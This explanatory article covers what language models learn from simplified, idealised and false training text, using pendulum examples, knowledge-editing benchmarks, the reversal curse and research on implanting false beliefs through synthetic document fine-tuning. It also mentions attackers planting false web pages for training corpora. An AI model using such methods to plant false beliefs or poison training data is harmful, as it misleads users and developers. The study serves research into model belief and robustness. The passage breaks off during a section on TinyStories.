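# Training language models on simplified or false text: what they learn

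## How language models learn from text, and the ways a text can depart from the truth

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of existing writing, much of which is incomplete or inaccurate. Children's books leave out most of what their authors know, physics exercises assume frictionless planes, and web pages repeat old mistakes. Researchers also write inaccurate text on purpose and train models on it to find out what the models learn. Whether a model learned what the text says is a separate question from whether what it learned is true, and a model can do well on either while failing the other.

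### Predicting the next token

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model can receive as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The model receives these tokens instead of the individual letters, which is one reason models have made mistakes when counting letters.

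A language model takes a sequence of tokens, called the context, and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program running the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and computes again. Models answer questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a capable model gives a high probability to "Charles" and, once that word is in the context, to "Darwin".

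The probabilities come from a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains as the strengths of the connections between the network's units. A small research model has a few million parameters, while OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them automatically.

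Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction was. For language models that measure is the cross-entropy loss. At a single position in the text it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the training document goes on with "all", the toy model above has a loss of −ln 0.44, or 0.82. Had the document gone on with "that", the loss would have been −ln 0.08, or 2.53. A probability of 1 for the actual next token means a loss of zero. Over a stretch of N tokens the loss is the average:

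loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(next token | all tokens before it)

An algorithm called gradient descent works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce this average, and makes the change. It then moves on to the next batch of text. Jurafsky and Martin say explicitly that the "correct" next word means the one that comes next in the corpus, the collected training text.

### A loss with no term for truth

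In a hypothetical corpus, ten documents contain the words "Compared with a light bob on the same string, a heavy pendulum bob swings". Seven continue with "faster" and three with "equally" (as in "equally fast"). The three are right, because the weight of the bob makes no difference. Each continuation counts as one token. The table gives the average loss of three possible models on this corpus and on a second corpus with the proportions reversed.

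| Probability of "faster" (false) | Probability of "equally" (true) | Loss with 7 false, 3 true documents | Loss with 3 false, 7 true documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.64 | 0.76 |

On the first corpus, the model that favours the false word has the lowest loss and the model that most strongly favours the true word has the highest, so gradient descent would push the second model towards the first. The order changes on the second corpus, although the physics is the same. There, a probability of 0.9 for the true word still gives a higher loss than 0.7, because three documents in ten use the false word. In general, if a share q of the documents continues with "faster" and the model gives that word a probability p, the average loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). This is lowest when p = q, so training pushes the model towards the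 word's frequency in the documents, whether or not the word is true.

Kalai and colleagues describe pretraining as density estimation, in which the model approximates the distribution its training text came from. Training might still favour the truth. A real corpus also contains tables of measured pendulum swings, worked exercises and clockmakers' manuals, and the same parameters have to predict all of them. True statements might fit together better than false ones and so be easier to predict jointly. Krestnikov's experiments in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) start from this idea, but Krestnikov notes that "models compress text, not reality", so any such advantage would have to come through the text.

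A false answer can therefore arise in different ways. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, give an example in which GPT-3 failed to learn a pattern from its training text and answered that the product of 1241 and 123 is 14812, when it is 152,643. A model that says a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck has learned a pattern from its training text, because people often write this. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that the training objective encourages because it is likely under the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues add the case in which the training text lacks the fact. A birthday follows no rule, so a model whose corpus never mentions a person's birthday can at best spread its probability over the calendar, and any date it gives is probably wrong, even if every sentence in the corpus was true.

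### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Dolma, an open English corpus, holds three trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code, books, encyclopedic material and social media posts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Before pretraining, developers clean the corpus by removing duplicates and running classifiers that score each document for quality. Jurafsky and Martin explain that these classifiers often give higher scores to material like Wikipedia, books and particular websites. Because the classifiers assess the kind of writing and do not check each claim, a false sentence in tidy prose can pass.

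Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of text. In its simplest form, it changes only the data and keeps the same loss function. Jurafsky and Martin describe this as continuing to train the model as if the new text came at the end of the pretraining corpus. The arithmetic in the table applies here too.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. It freezes the pretrained weights, trains only pairs of much smaller matrices, and adds each pair's product to the frozen weights. For GPT-3, the trainable parameters can be as few as 0.01% of the model's total. The objective is still next-token prediction.

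Companies that offer chatbots add training stages with other objectives. Reinforcement learning makes outputs more probable if they earn a reward, which may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. An automatic check makes correctness part of the objective, but only for what it tests. A false statement in a user's prompt may well affect the reply, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, and in that sense the model has learned nothing from it.

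### Simplified, idealised and false text

A pendulum is a weight, called the bob, that hangs from a fixed point and swings. It can be used to illustrate each of the three main ways a text can give less than the full truth.

**Simplified text** is true but uses fewer or plainer words and leaves out detail. For example, "A longer pendulum swings more slowly" omits how much more slowly (a string four times as long doubles the time of a swing). It also omits the condition that both pendulums hang in the same place, which matters because a pendulum swings more slowly in the Moon's weaker gravity. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, compare simplification to lossy compression, which makes a picture file smaller by discarding some fine detail. In their example, people who "relaxed on the sideline benches" at sunset become people who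 "sat on the benches", which omits the relaxing but adds nothing untrue. They distinguish simplification from summary, which aims at brevity and may change the content or its order to achieve it.

**Idealised text** is false in known respects but close enough to the truth for a stated purpose. An example is "The period of a pendulum is 2π√(L/g)", where the period is the time of one full swing there and back, L is the length of the string and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. For a one-metre string, the formula gives 2.01 seconds. The force that pulls the bob back is proportional to the sine of its angle from the vertical, but the derivation uses the angle itself because the equation then has a simple solution. As a result, the formula leaves out the effect of the width of the swing. A real pendulum takes longer than the formula gives, by less than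 0.2% if it starts at 10 degrees and by about 18% if it starts at 90. The formula also assumes a weightless string and no friction. The university textbook chapter *Oscillatory Motion and Waves* limits the formula to swings of less than about 15 degrees, where the error is small and its source is known.

**False text** asserts what its makers know to be untrue, such as "A heavier bob swings faster." Gravity pulls harder on a heavier bob, but the bob also needs proportionally more force to accelerate, so the mass cancels out of the equation. Limiting the claim to small angles doesn't make it true, and there is no known purpose for which it is accurate enough.

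These definitions depend on the state of the world and on what the makers of the text know, but the loss includes neither. The training procedure processes the three statements as strings of tokens with much the same vocabulary, and a warning such as "for small angles" can affect training only if somebody has written it into the document.

### Hard cases

Galileo believed that a pendulum takes as long for a wide swing as for a narrow one. An old textbook that repeats this in good faith contains an error but is not false text. The same claim in a modern course, preceded by the condition that the angles are small, is idealised. If a researcher today picks the old book because it is wrong and trains a model on it as though it were current, the book becomes false text. The classification therefore depends on what the person assembling the training text knows and intends. An outdated textbook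 that enters a web corpus unnoticed is none of the three. It is a mistake, although it affects the loss in the same way as a deliberate falsehood in the same words.

Current textbooks can also blur the line between idealisation and fact. The online chapter *Pendulums* describes the period as "completely independent" of the mass and the maximum displacement, then one sentence later as only "nearly independent". The period of a simple pendulum is completely independent of mass, but its independence of displacement is an idealisation, which the first sentence states as fact. A model that trains on that sentence without the next one gets the idealisation with no hint of its limits.

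A novel is harder to classify because its author writes sentences she knows to be untrue but doesn't assert them. The novel is therefore not false text, but a sentence from it can be a false answer to a factual question. Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, which excludes claims that hold only within a belief system or tradition, such as "Libras have friendly personalities". One of their questions asks which rules all artificial intelligences currently follow. The tempting wrong answer is the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories. Yet fiction also contains a great deal of true information about how people talk, what they want and what happens to a dropped glass. Stories written in a young child's vocabulary belong with simplified text because, although their events are invented, they mostly use words and depict everyday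 objects in ways that match real life.

A rounded number can be a simplification, an idealisation or a falsehood, depending on how it is used. "g is about 9.8" is a simplification because it is true and has fewer digits. A teacher who sets g to 10 to make the sums easier is idealising, and she can work out in advance that this gives a one-metre pendulum a period of 1.99 seconds, an error of 1%. Someone who says "g is exactly 10" while knowing otherwise is stating a falsehood. The *Pendulums* chapter contains a borderline case. It gives the difference between an angle and its sine as less than 1% for angles under 15 degrees, but the difference passes 1% at about 14 degrees and reaches 1.15% at 15. This is harmless as a rule of thumb, but it is a small error in training data for a model meant to do precise trigonometry.

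### Why people train on such text

One reason to simplify training text is to study small models. A network with a few million parameters can capture little of the variety of text on the web, so researchers use plainer text to find out what such a small model can learn. Velasco and Roque describe earlier work of this kind, including short stories written only with words that three- and four-year-olds know, and the BabyLM Challenge, a competition in which entrants train models on fewer than 100 million words.

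Artificial text is also cheap to produce, and its makers control what it contains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that data from algorithms and simulations have begun to replace some of the human labour in the later stages of training. For an experimenter, control matters more than cost. Krestnikov, for instance, has a program write each mathematical problem twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a faulty one. He can fix exactly how often right and wrong answers occur, keep their format alike, and list every wrong answer the program could have written, which nobody can do for text from the web.

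Researchers use deliberately false text to study belief in language models. If a model's answers contradict the false claim that heavier pendulum bobs swing faster before fine-tuning and support it afterwards, the new documents are the likely cause. A true claim would be harder to trace because it might already have been in the pretraining corpus. Synthetic document fine-tuning applies this method on a larger scale, using many machine-written documents that all presuppose one chosen claim. The model may still repeat the claim only in familiar wording and be unable to use it elsewhere.

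Much inaccurate text gets into training data without developers intending it. Kalai and colleagues assume that a large corpus contains "errors and half-truths", and they list the copying of such errors as one cause of false output. Some false text may be planted deliberately, since an attacker can publish web pages for developers to collect. Nobody has a list of the false sentences in a corpus of trillions of tokens, so experimenters who want to know how falsehoods affect a model usually have to write the falsehoods themselves.

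## Telling knowledge from correct answers

A researcher who fine-tunes a model on documents about pendulums can score its answers against the documents or against how pendulums actually swing. If the documents are accurate, the two scores agree and one is enough. If they are false, the scores differ, and readers can't tell which one a researcher means if she reports only "accuracy".

### Two yardsticks

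The table gives the four possible combinations for the question of how a bob's weight affects its swing.

| | The answer is true | The answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the training text | Text: weight makes no difference. Answer: weight makes no difference. | Text: heavier bobs swing faster. Answer: heavier bobs swing faster. |
| Disagrees with the training text | Text: heavier bobs swing faster. Answer: weight makes no difference. | Text: heavier bobs swing faster. Answer: heavier bobs swing more slowly. |

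A model that gives the true answer after training on false text has probably kept what it learned in pretraining. This is a success on a general knowledge test, but a failure for an experimenter who wanted to implant the false claim. The same model can also answer questions about one claim inconsistently, for instance by repeating the falsehood when asked about it directly but ignoring it when answering a related question.

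Philosophers usually hold that a person can know only what is true. On this view, people can believe that heavier pendulum bobs swing faster, but they can't know it, because it is false. Papers on "knowledge editing" use the word more loosely, for any information a model has, so the "implanted knowledge" they describe may be false. The term "implanted belief" avoids this confusion. Truth isn't enough for knowledge either, since a model can correctly guess a stranger's birthday without knowing it.

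### A lookup table and a reasoner

Two computer programs could be built from the documents about heavy bobs. The first is a lookup table that stores 1,000 questions with their answers and prints the stored answer when a question matches exactly. The second, a reasoner, stores the rule that heavier bobs swing faster, along with facts about metals and clocks, and works out each answer. Both programs give identical answers to the 1,000 stored questions, so no way of scoring those answers can tell the programs apart.

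The table and the reasoner differ on a new question. The owner of a pendulum clock with a very light rod replaces the brass bob with an aluminium one of the same shape. Does the clock now gain or lose time? The table has no entry for this. The reasoner works out that aluminium is lighter, so the bob must swing more slowly and the clock must lose time. This answer follows from the documents but is wrong for a real clock.

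A lookup table of memorised answers could include any question an examiner thinks of, so no finite exam rules out a large enough table. But combining each of 200 facts about metals with each of 200 facts about clocks takes 40,000 entries, and a third set of 200 raises that to eight million. The more freely an examiner combines facts, the less likely it is that memorised answers explain a good score. A neural network may also answer some questions with fixed wording and others from a claim it can apply to new questions, so researchers measure the degree to which it knows something.

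Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, call this degree belief depth. They define it as how far an implanted fact behaves like the facts a model learned in pretraining, and they measure three properties:

1. Generality: the model uses the claim in relevant tasks and reasoning, even where the subject is only indirectly related.
2. Robustness: the claim survives the model's own scrutiny and direct challenges from others.
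3. Internal representation: the model's internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements.

The standard is comparative, so an implanted claim doesn't have to behave better than the model's ordinary knowledge.

### Recall and paraphrase

The easiest test is to ask the model for the claim in the words of the training text and then in other words. Researchers in knowledge editing, who try to change single facts in a trained model, routinely do this. They write a fact as a triplet of entity, relation and object, such as (Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami), and an edit replaces the object. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard evaluation, which checks that the model produces the new object, that it still does so when the prompt is paraphrased, and that unrelated facts stay as they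 were.

A model that answers a paraphrased question correctly must have learned more than a list of exact sentences, but it may still be responding only to "Messi" and "plays for" appearing together. Slocum and colleagues removed most of the shared wording by asking questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean of models that had seen the claim only in English documents. They also placed questions among up to ten distracting clauses, to check whether the model had only learned to react to a trigger word. All of these questions can be answered by stating the fact, so they don't test whether the model can use it.

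Two models can also recall a claim equally well but differ in how well they can use it. Slocum and colleagues kept the training set at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. Using more prompts made little difference to scores on direct questions but greatly improved scores on indirect ones.

The answer format also affects how much a correct answer shows. Guessing on two-option multiple-choice questions yields 50% on average, and a model can rate the right option above the wrong one while giving most of its probability to a third answer that isn't listed. In a harder version, which the same team calls context comparison, the model reads full descriptions of the true and the false world and must say which is more likely to be real.

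### Reversed questions

Anyone who learns that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can also say who directed the film. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models can do this. The director and her film are invented, so neither could have appeared in a model's pretraining data. One training set put the name before the description and another put the description first. Each set had 30 facts, with 30 wordings of each fact. A third set gave other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on all three sets and asked it questions in both directions.

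| Order in the training text | Correct, question in the same order | Correct, question reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. Berglund and colleagues also checked probabilities, in case the reversed scores missed some partial learning. Given a description, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. They call this failure the reversal curse.

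The loss function may explain this. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" raises the probability of the description after the name. The model never has to predict the name from the description in that document, so it can lower its loss there without getting better at that prediction. Later work supports the idea that the training objective matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% on a reversed task for GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which was trained to predict the next token. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions.

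Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, giving 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent, it could name the child in only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and the company may have trained the model to withhold information about private individuals.

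The reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A", limits what models get from training documents. GPT-4 easily reverses a statement that is in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues add that a model might have inferred the reversed fact in training and still not produce it, since training rewards likely text. The most important example for judging belief depth is that GPT-4 can name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, fails to name her son. Since ordinary true knowledge also fails this test, an implanted claim that fails it may be no shallower than the rest of what the model knows. Passing the test is informative only if the claim appeared in one order in training, and a set of thousands of varied documents will probably contain both orders.

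### Implications and multi-step questions

If Prince had another brother, other facts would also change. Cohen and colleagues call these changes ripple effects and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them. It contains 5,000 edits based on Wikidata, a public database of triplets. Some edits are recent true facts. The researchers made the others false by replacing the object of a triplet with another of the same kind, such as making London the capital of France. Questions about each edit cover six criteria, which the table illustrates with an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince.

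| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe. |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's. |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe. |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling. |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling. |
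| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person. |

The example of logical generalisation is a reversed question, so a model may fail it because of the reversal curse alone. The two kinds of compositionality need a second fact and come closest to separating the lookup table from the reasoner. Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five language models. The methods usually changed the target fact but did poorly on most of the criteria. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, worked best.

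*MQuAKE* (2023) focuses on questions that take several steps, or hops, to answer. *PokeMQA* (2023), which uses the same benchmark, describes questions of two, three and four hops, with one set built on counterfactual edits and another on real changes over time. With the real changes and an older model, GPT-J, every editing method except fine-tuning produced near-perfect recall of the edits, but performance on multi-hop questions fell well below the unedited model's. It rose substantially when the edited model wrote out its intermediate steps. The edited fact was evidently available but the model failed to use it when it had to answer in one go, so a wrong answer to a multi-hop question is weak evidence that the fact is missing.

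A two-hop answer may also be wrong because the model lacks the unedited fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates the causes by scoring the edited hop, the unedited hop and the full two-hop question. It uses 240 questions in which the edited fact comes first and 359 in which it comes second. A model can also reach a correct final answer through wrong intermediate answers, so *PokeMQA* uses a stricter score that requires every intermediate answer to be correct.

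Researchers disagree about which implications are hardest. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the hardest category, while *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on the two-hop questions and that performance falls as the number of steps increases.

A deeper difficulty is that a false claim doesn't always have definite implications. Cohen and colleagues suggest that moving Rome from Italy to France would change the language spoken there, but people in a French city could speak Italian. Slocum and colleagues raise the same problem about gravity. If it weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the year might have a different length, or some other mechanism might preserve it. An examiner who marks only one answer as correct may therefore be testing whether the model makes the same guess she does.

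### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on documents claiming that heavier pendulum bobs swing faster, then asks it three sets of 100 questions. The numbers here are invented. The clock questions resemble the one about the aluminium bob. The belief rate is the share of graded answers that agree with the implanted claim, excluding ambiguous answers.

| Questions | Agree with the false claim | Agree with the truth | Ambiguous | Belief rate |
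|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 97 | 3 | 0 | 97% |
| Paraphrases | 90 | 8 | 2 | 92% |
| Clock questions | 9 | 51 | 40 | 15% |

The model might do badly on clocks because it knows too little about them. To check, the researcher asks for the background facts separately. The model answers correctly 98% of the time that aluminium is lighter than brass, and 95% of the time that a clock with a slower pendulum loses time. If the steps succeeded independently of one another, the share of clock answers that agree with the false claim should be about

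0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.84

The observed share is 0.09. Missing background knowledge can't account for a gap that large, so the output is brittle, meaning the model has mostly learned what to answer when asked about pendulum bobs. The pattern reverses when the answers are scored for truth. Only 3% of the answers in the training wording are true, compared with 51% of the answers about clocks, which the fine-tuning hardly affected.

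The researcher could then ask the model to write out its steps. If its clock answers now matched the false claim, she would conclude that the model had stored the claim in a usable form but rarely applied it unless asked to write out its steps.

### Practical tasks and rough estimates

The model can tell from a question about pendulums which topic to draw on. Slocum and colleagues test generality with questions where the implanted claim is relevant but not stated. One of their false claims is that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model might be asked to write code for a smart oven (a downstream task), answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries (causal implications), or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget from plausible guesses (a Fermi estimate). The claim should affect the budget because, as Slocum and colleagues explain,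 hotter ovens would wear out at a different rate.

A second language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judges whether each response fits the true or the false account better. It can grade open-ended work, but it can also reward a response that mentions the claim while barely relying on it. Another implanted falsehood is that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. Slocum and colleagues published three estimates of the tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The fine-tuned model cited the invented research and estimated $66 million. A model that had the claim only in its prompt also cited it and estimated $23 million. A third model, which had undergone mechanistic editing (small changes to selected weights), didn't mention the claim and estimated $23.4 million. The last two estimates are almost equal, although only one of those responses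 used the claim. The $66 million estimate is higher because it assumes larger classes and higher fees and adds $12.7 million of research income, and the response doesn't show how much of this depends on the Fibonacci claim.

A stricter test would vary only the input that the claim affects and compare the numbers. It would be somewhat less realistic, since real tasks seldom isolate one assumption. The prompted model also shows that applying a claim widely isn't enough for belief. A model can do this because the claim is in its prompt, as an actor can apply the facts of a play.

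### Self-critique, debate and longer reasoning

Putting a model under pressure is meant to show whether it would defend a claim or has merely adopted it. Slocum and colleagues told the model that its recent fine-tuning contained something false, and told it to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the implanted claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns. To test longer reasoning, they had another model, Qwen3-32B, think in up to 30 steps or for simulated periods from five seconds to a full working day. They stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself beyond that.

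If a model abandons a claim under such challenges, it held the claim shallowly, at least compared with the facts it keeps. A claim that the model keeps is harder to interpret. The lookup table from the thought experiment would keep its answer under every challenge that leaves the final question unchanged, because it cannot weigh arguments. Robustness is therefore evidence of belief only in a system that has also shown generality.

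The strength of the challenge also matters. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment on abortion, and one implanted falsehood is that they passed it by 52% to 48%. In a published debate with the fine-tuned model, the opponent argued that such a narrow majority could hardly have had immediate legal effects, but never mentioned that the amendment had failed. The model's refusal to give way is weak evidence of conviction, because a well-informed person who had misremembered the result could also have refused.

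A model can abandon an implanted belief under pressure even if the belief isn't shallow. When Slocum and colleagues gave the trained model a made-up web search result containing the true account, its belief in the implanted claim fell substantially. For most types of fact, a search result containing the false account moved the original model about as far in the other direction. Both models were responding to an apparently authoritative source, as a reasonable person might. A robustness test therefore needs a control that puts true beliefs under the same pressure as false ones.

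### Looking inside with probes

A probe uses the model's internal representations instead of its answers. As a model processes a sentence, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers collect the activations at one layer for the last token of many statements whose truth they know, then look for a direction in the space of these lists that separates true statements from false ones.

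A logistic probe computes the probability that the statement is true as

p(true) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w · x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b to minimise the average of −ln p for the true statements and −ln(1 − p) for the false ones. This is the cross-entropy loss again, but now people label the statements as true or false, so the loss depends on whether each statement is true.

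The mass-mean probe needs no step-by-step training. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, give its direction as the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones:

θ = x̄(true) − x̄(false), and p(true) = σ(θ · x)

In an invented example, each statement's activations are two numbers, centred on zero. If the true statements average (1, 0.5) and the false ones (−1, −0.5), then θ is (2, 1). A new statement with activations (0.8, −0.4) gives 2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.4) = 1.2, and σ(1.2) is 0.77, so the probe classes the statement as true.

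Slocum and colleagues trained logistic probes on layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 true and false statements about which category something belongs to, such as company or plant. They applied the probes to multiple-choice questions about the implanted facts. A question counts towards the implanted belief only if the probe classes the false answer as true *and* the true answer as false. A high rate means that the model represents the implanted falsehoods like ordinary true statements along the direction the probes learned.

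That direction may track something other than truth. Schouten and colleagues review evidence that probe outputs also vary with sentence length and word frequency, and that some probes fail on negated sentences. A probe might even detect what most people believe. In their own experiments, Schouten and colleagues placed a premise before each statement. One logistic probe for Llama 2 7B was trained on statements without premises, and an unrelated or scrambled premise changed its output about as much as a relevant one did. But the direction does affect model outputs. When the researchers shifted a premise's activations along it in Llama 2 13B, the probabilities of statements that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points.

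Slocum and colleagues also used an adversarial probe, which is designed to be better at exposing implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 other facts that they had not implanted. Each of the 60 facts has its own set of statements, called a domain. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 domains, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each domain. The probe therefore learns from examples of implanted falsehoods, but never from the one it is tested on. The implanted true facts are meant to stop it from simply detecting claims that came from synthetic documents.

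If this probe classes a new falsehood as true, the experiment has found no single direction that distinguishes the falsehood from true statements, though a more complicated classifier or another layer might. If the probe classes the falsehood as false, the model may represent it as untrue, but the probe may instead be responding to style. Slocum and colleagues broke one adversarial probe down into interpretable features and found that some responded to how normal or unsurprising a text was. Their synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text did. If the documents presented false facts as more astonishing than true ones, a probe could separate the two by tone, and including implanted true facts would not prevent this.

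### From passing the tests to believing the claim

Slocum and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* as one inspiration for their framework. Dennett treats attributing beliefs as a strategy for predicting behaviour. For example, a person playing against a chess computer predicts its moves better by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen than by tracing its circuits. Dennett holds that if attributing certain beliefs to a system reliably predicts its behaviour across a wide range of situations, the system has those beliefs, and there is no further fact to discover.

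This view explains why the tests need to be so varied. We can predict the reasoner's answers about clocks by assuming it believes that heavier bobs swing faster, but we can't predict the lookup table's answers that way. The view also allows for cases where there is no clear answer to whether a model believes something. After one fine-tuning, a model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but called the law false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text. Dennett could accept that neither "believes" nor "doesn't believe" fits such a model well. Philosophers who take beliefs to be inner representations would want to look inside the model, so a probe matters to them in its own right, while for Dennett it matters only as far as it helps to predict behaviour.

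The argument from passing the tests to believing the claim can run as follows:

1. To believe a claim is to be in a state that makes the claim guide answers, inferences and actions as one's other beliefs do.
2. Tests of generality and robustness sample the situations in which this guidance would show, and probes look for the state itself.
3. The model passes, which means that the implanted claim performs about as well as facts from pretraining.
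4. No other explanation accounts for the passes equally well.
5. Therefore the model believes the claim, in whatever sense it believes the other things it has learned.

The conclusion is conditional on language models having beliefs, so someone who denies that they do can accept it without changing her mind. Even if models have beliefs, there is reason to question the third and fourth premises.

A model fine-tuned on false text could be playing a role. Slocum and colleagues tested this by instructing an ordinary model to pretend that a false account was true. It did well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, so those tests can't distinguish pretence from belief. It did badly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning, and when a false answer would cause real harm, it abandoned many falsehoods that the fine-tuned models kept. This is evidence that the fine-tuned models weren't role-playing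 the way a prompted model does. The comparison can't rule out a role learned in fine-tuning, which might persist more because it doesn't depend on a prompt.

Mistakes by the judge can raise or lower the scores. As an invented example, suppose a judge recognises 90% of the responses that express the false belief and wrongly flags 15% of those that don't. If the true rate is 10%, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90, or 22.5%, more than double. Grading the original model with the same judge gives an idea of how large this error is. The scores also depend on the judge's instructions. For causal implications, Slocum and colleagues tell the judge to count a response that never mentions the false claim as agreement with the truth. For practical tasks, they tell the judge to choose "ambiguous" when in doubt, so belief rates from the two tests are not directly comparable.

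Discarding ambiguous answers removes noise, but it can also remove evidence of uncertainty. The original model declined to answer 50% of open-ended questions about events after the models' training data ended, compared with 20% for the fine-tuned model. Slocum and colleagues calculated belief rates from the remaining answers, so the two models' rates are based on different selections of responses. If a model has a belief rate of 80% but half its answers were discarded, the share of all its answers that lean towards the false claim could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Reporting the number of discarded answers beside the belief rate would let readers work out this range.

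The most serious problem with the generality tests is that the training documents may already contain the implications being tested. Slocum and colleagues generate their documents from a description several paragraphs long that includes the claim and some of its consequences. The description for the Fibonacci falsehood includes the detail that high-frequency trading firms have built the effect into their algorithms. One of the practical tasks is to improve a high-frequency trading algorithm, and its wording includes a hint that traders cluster around certain price levels, so a model could pass by recalling a sentence. The researchers include consequences partly because a false claim alone leaves too many of them unclear, as the question about gravity and the length of the year shows. An examiner therefore has to find consequences that follow clearly from the claim but don't appear in the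 documents, and can search the documents for each one before asking about it.

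## What models learn from simplified text

Because simplified text is true, the main question is whether what a model learns from it transfers to other kinds of text. A model trained only on plain sentences might write plain sentences well but fail on a newspaper article. It also can't learn the details the simplification left out.

### A small world of children's stories

In early 2023, language models with about 125 million parameters could rarely write more than a few coherent words, even after long training. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) tested whether coherent English requires a larger network or whether web text covers too many subjects for a small one to learn. Eldan and Li made a corpus that kept grammar, everyday facts and simple reasoning but covered very few subjects.

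OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, with instructions to use only words that a typical three-year-old would understand. The main difficulty was getting varied stories, because a model given the same prompt repeatedly produces very similar ones. Eldan and Li therefore collected about 1,500 basic words and required each story to include a verb, a noun and an adjective picked at random from them, along with features such as a dialogue or a plot twist. Given "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" and asked for a bad ending, GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl named Lily who decorates her room in an ancient house until a thunderstorm brings down the roof.

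The vocabulary limit was an instruction to the writing model, and models follow such instructions only loosely. *On the Automatic Generation and Simplification of Children's Stories* (2023) reports a separate experiment in which language models roughly matched the average difficulty of their words to the target age, but none of their 750 stories kept entirely to words for children of six or younger.

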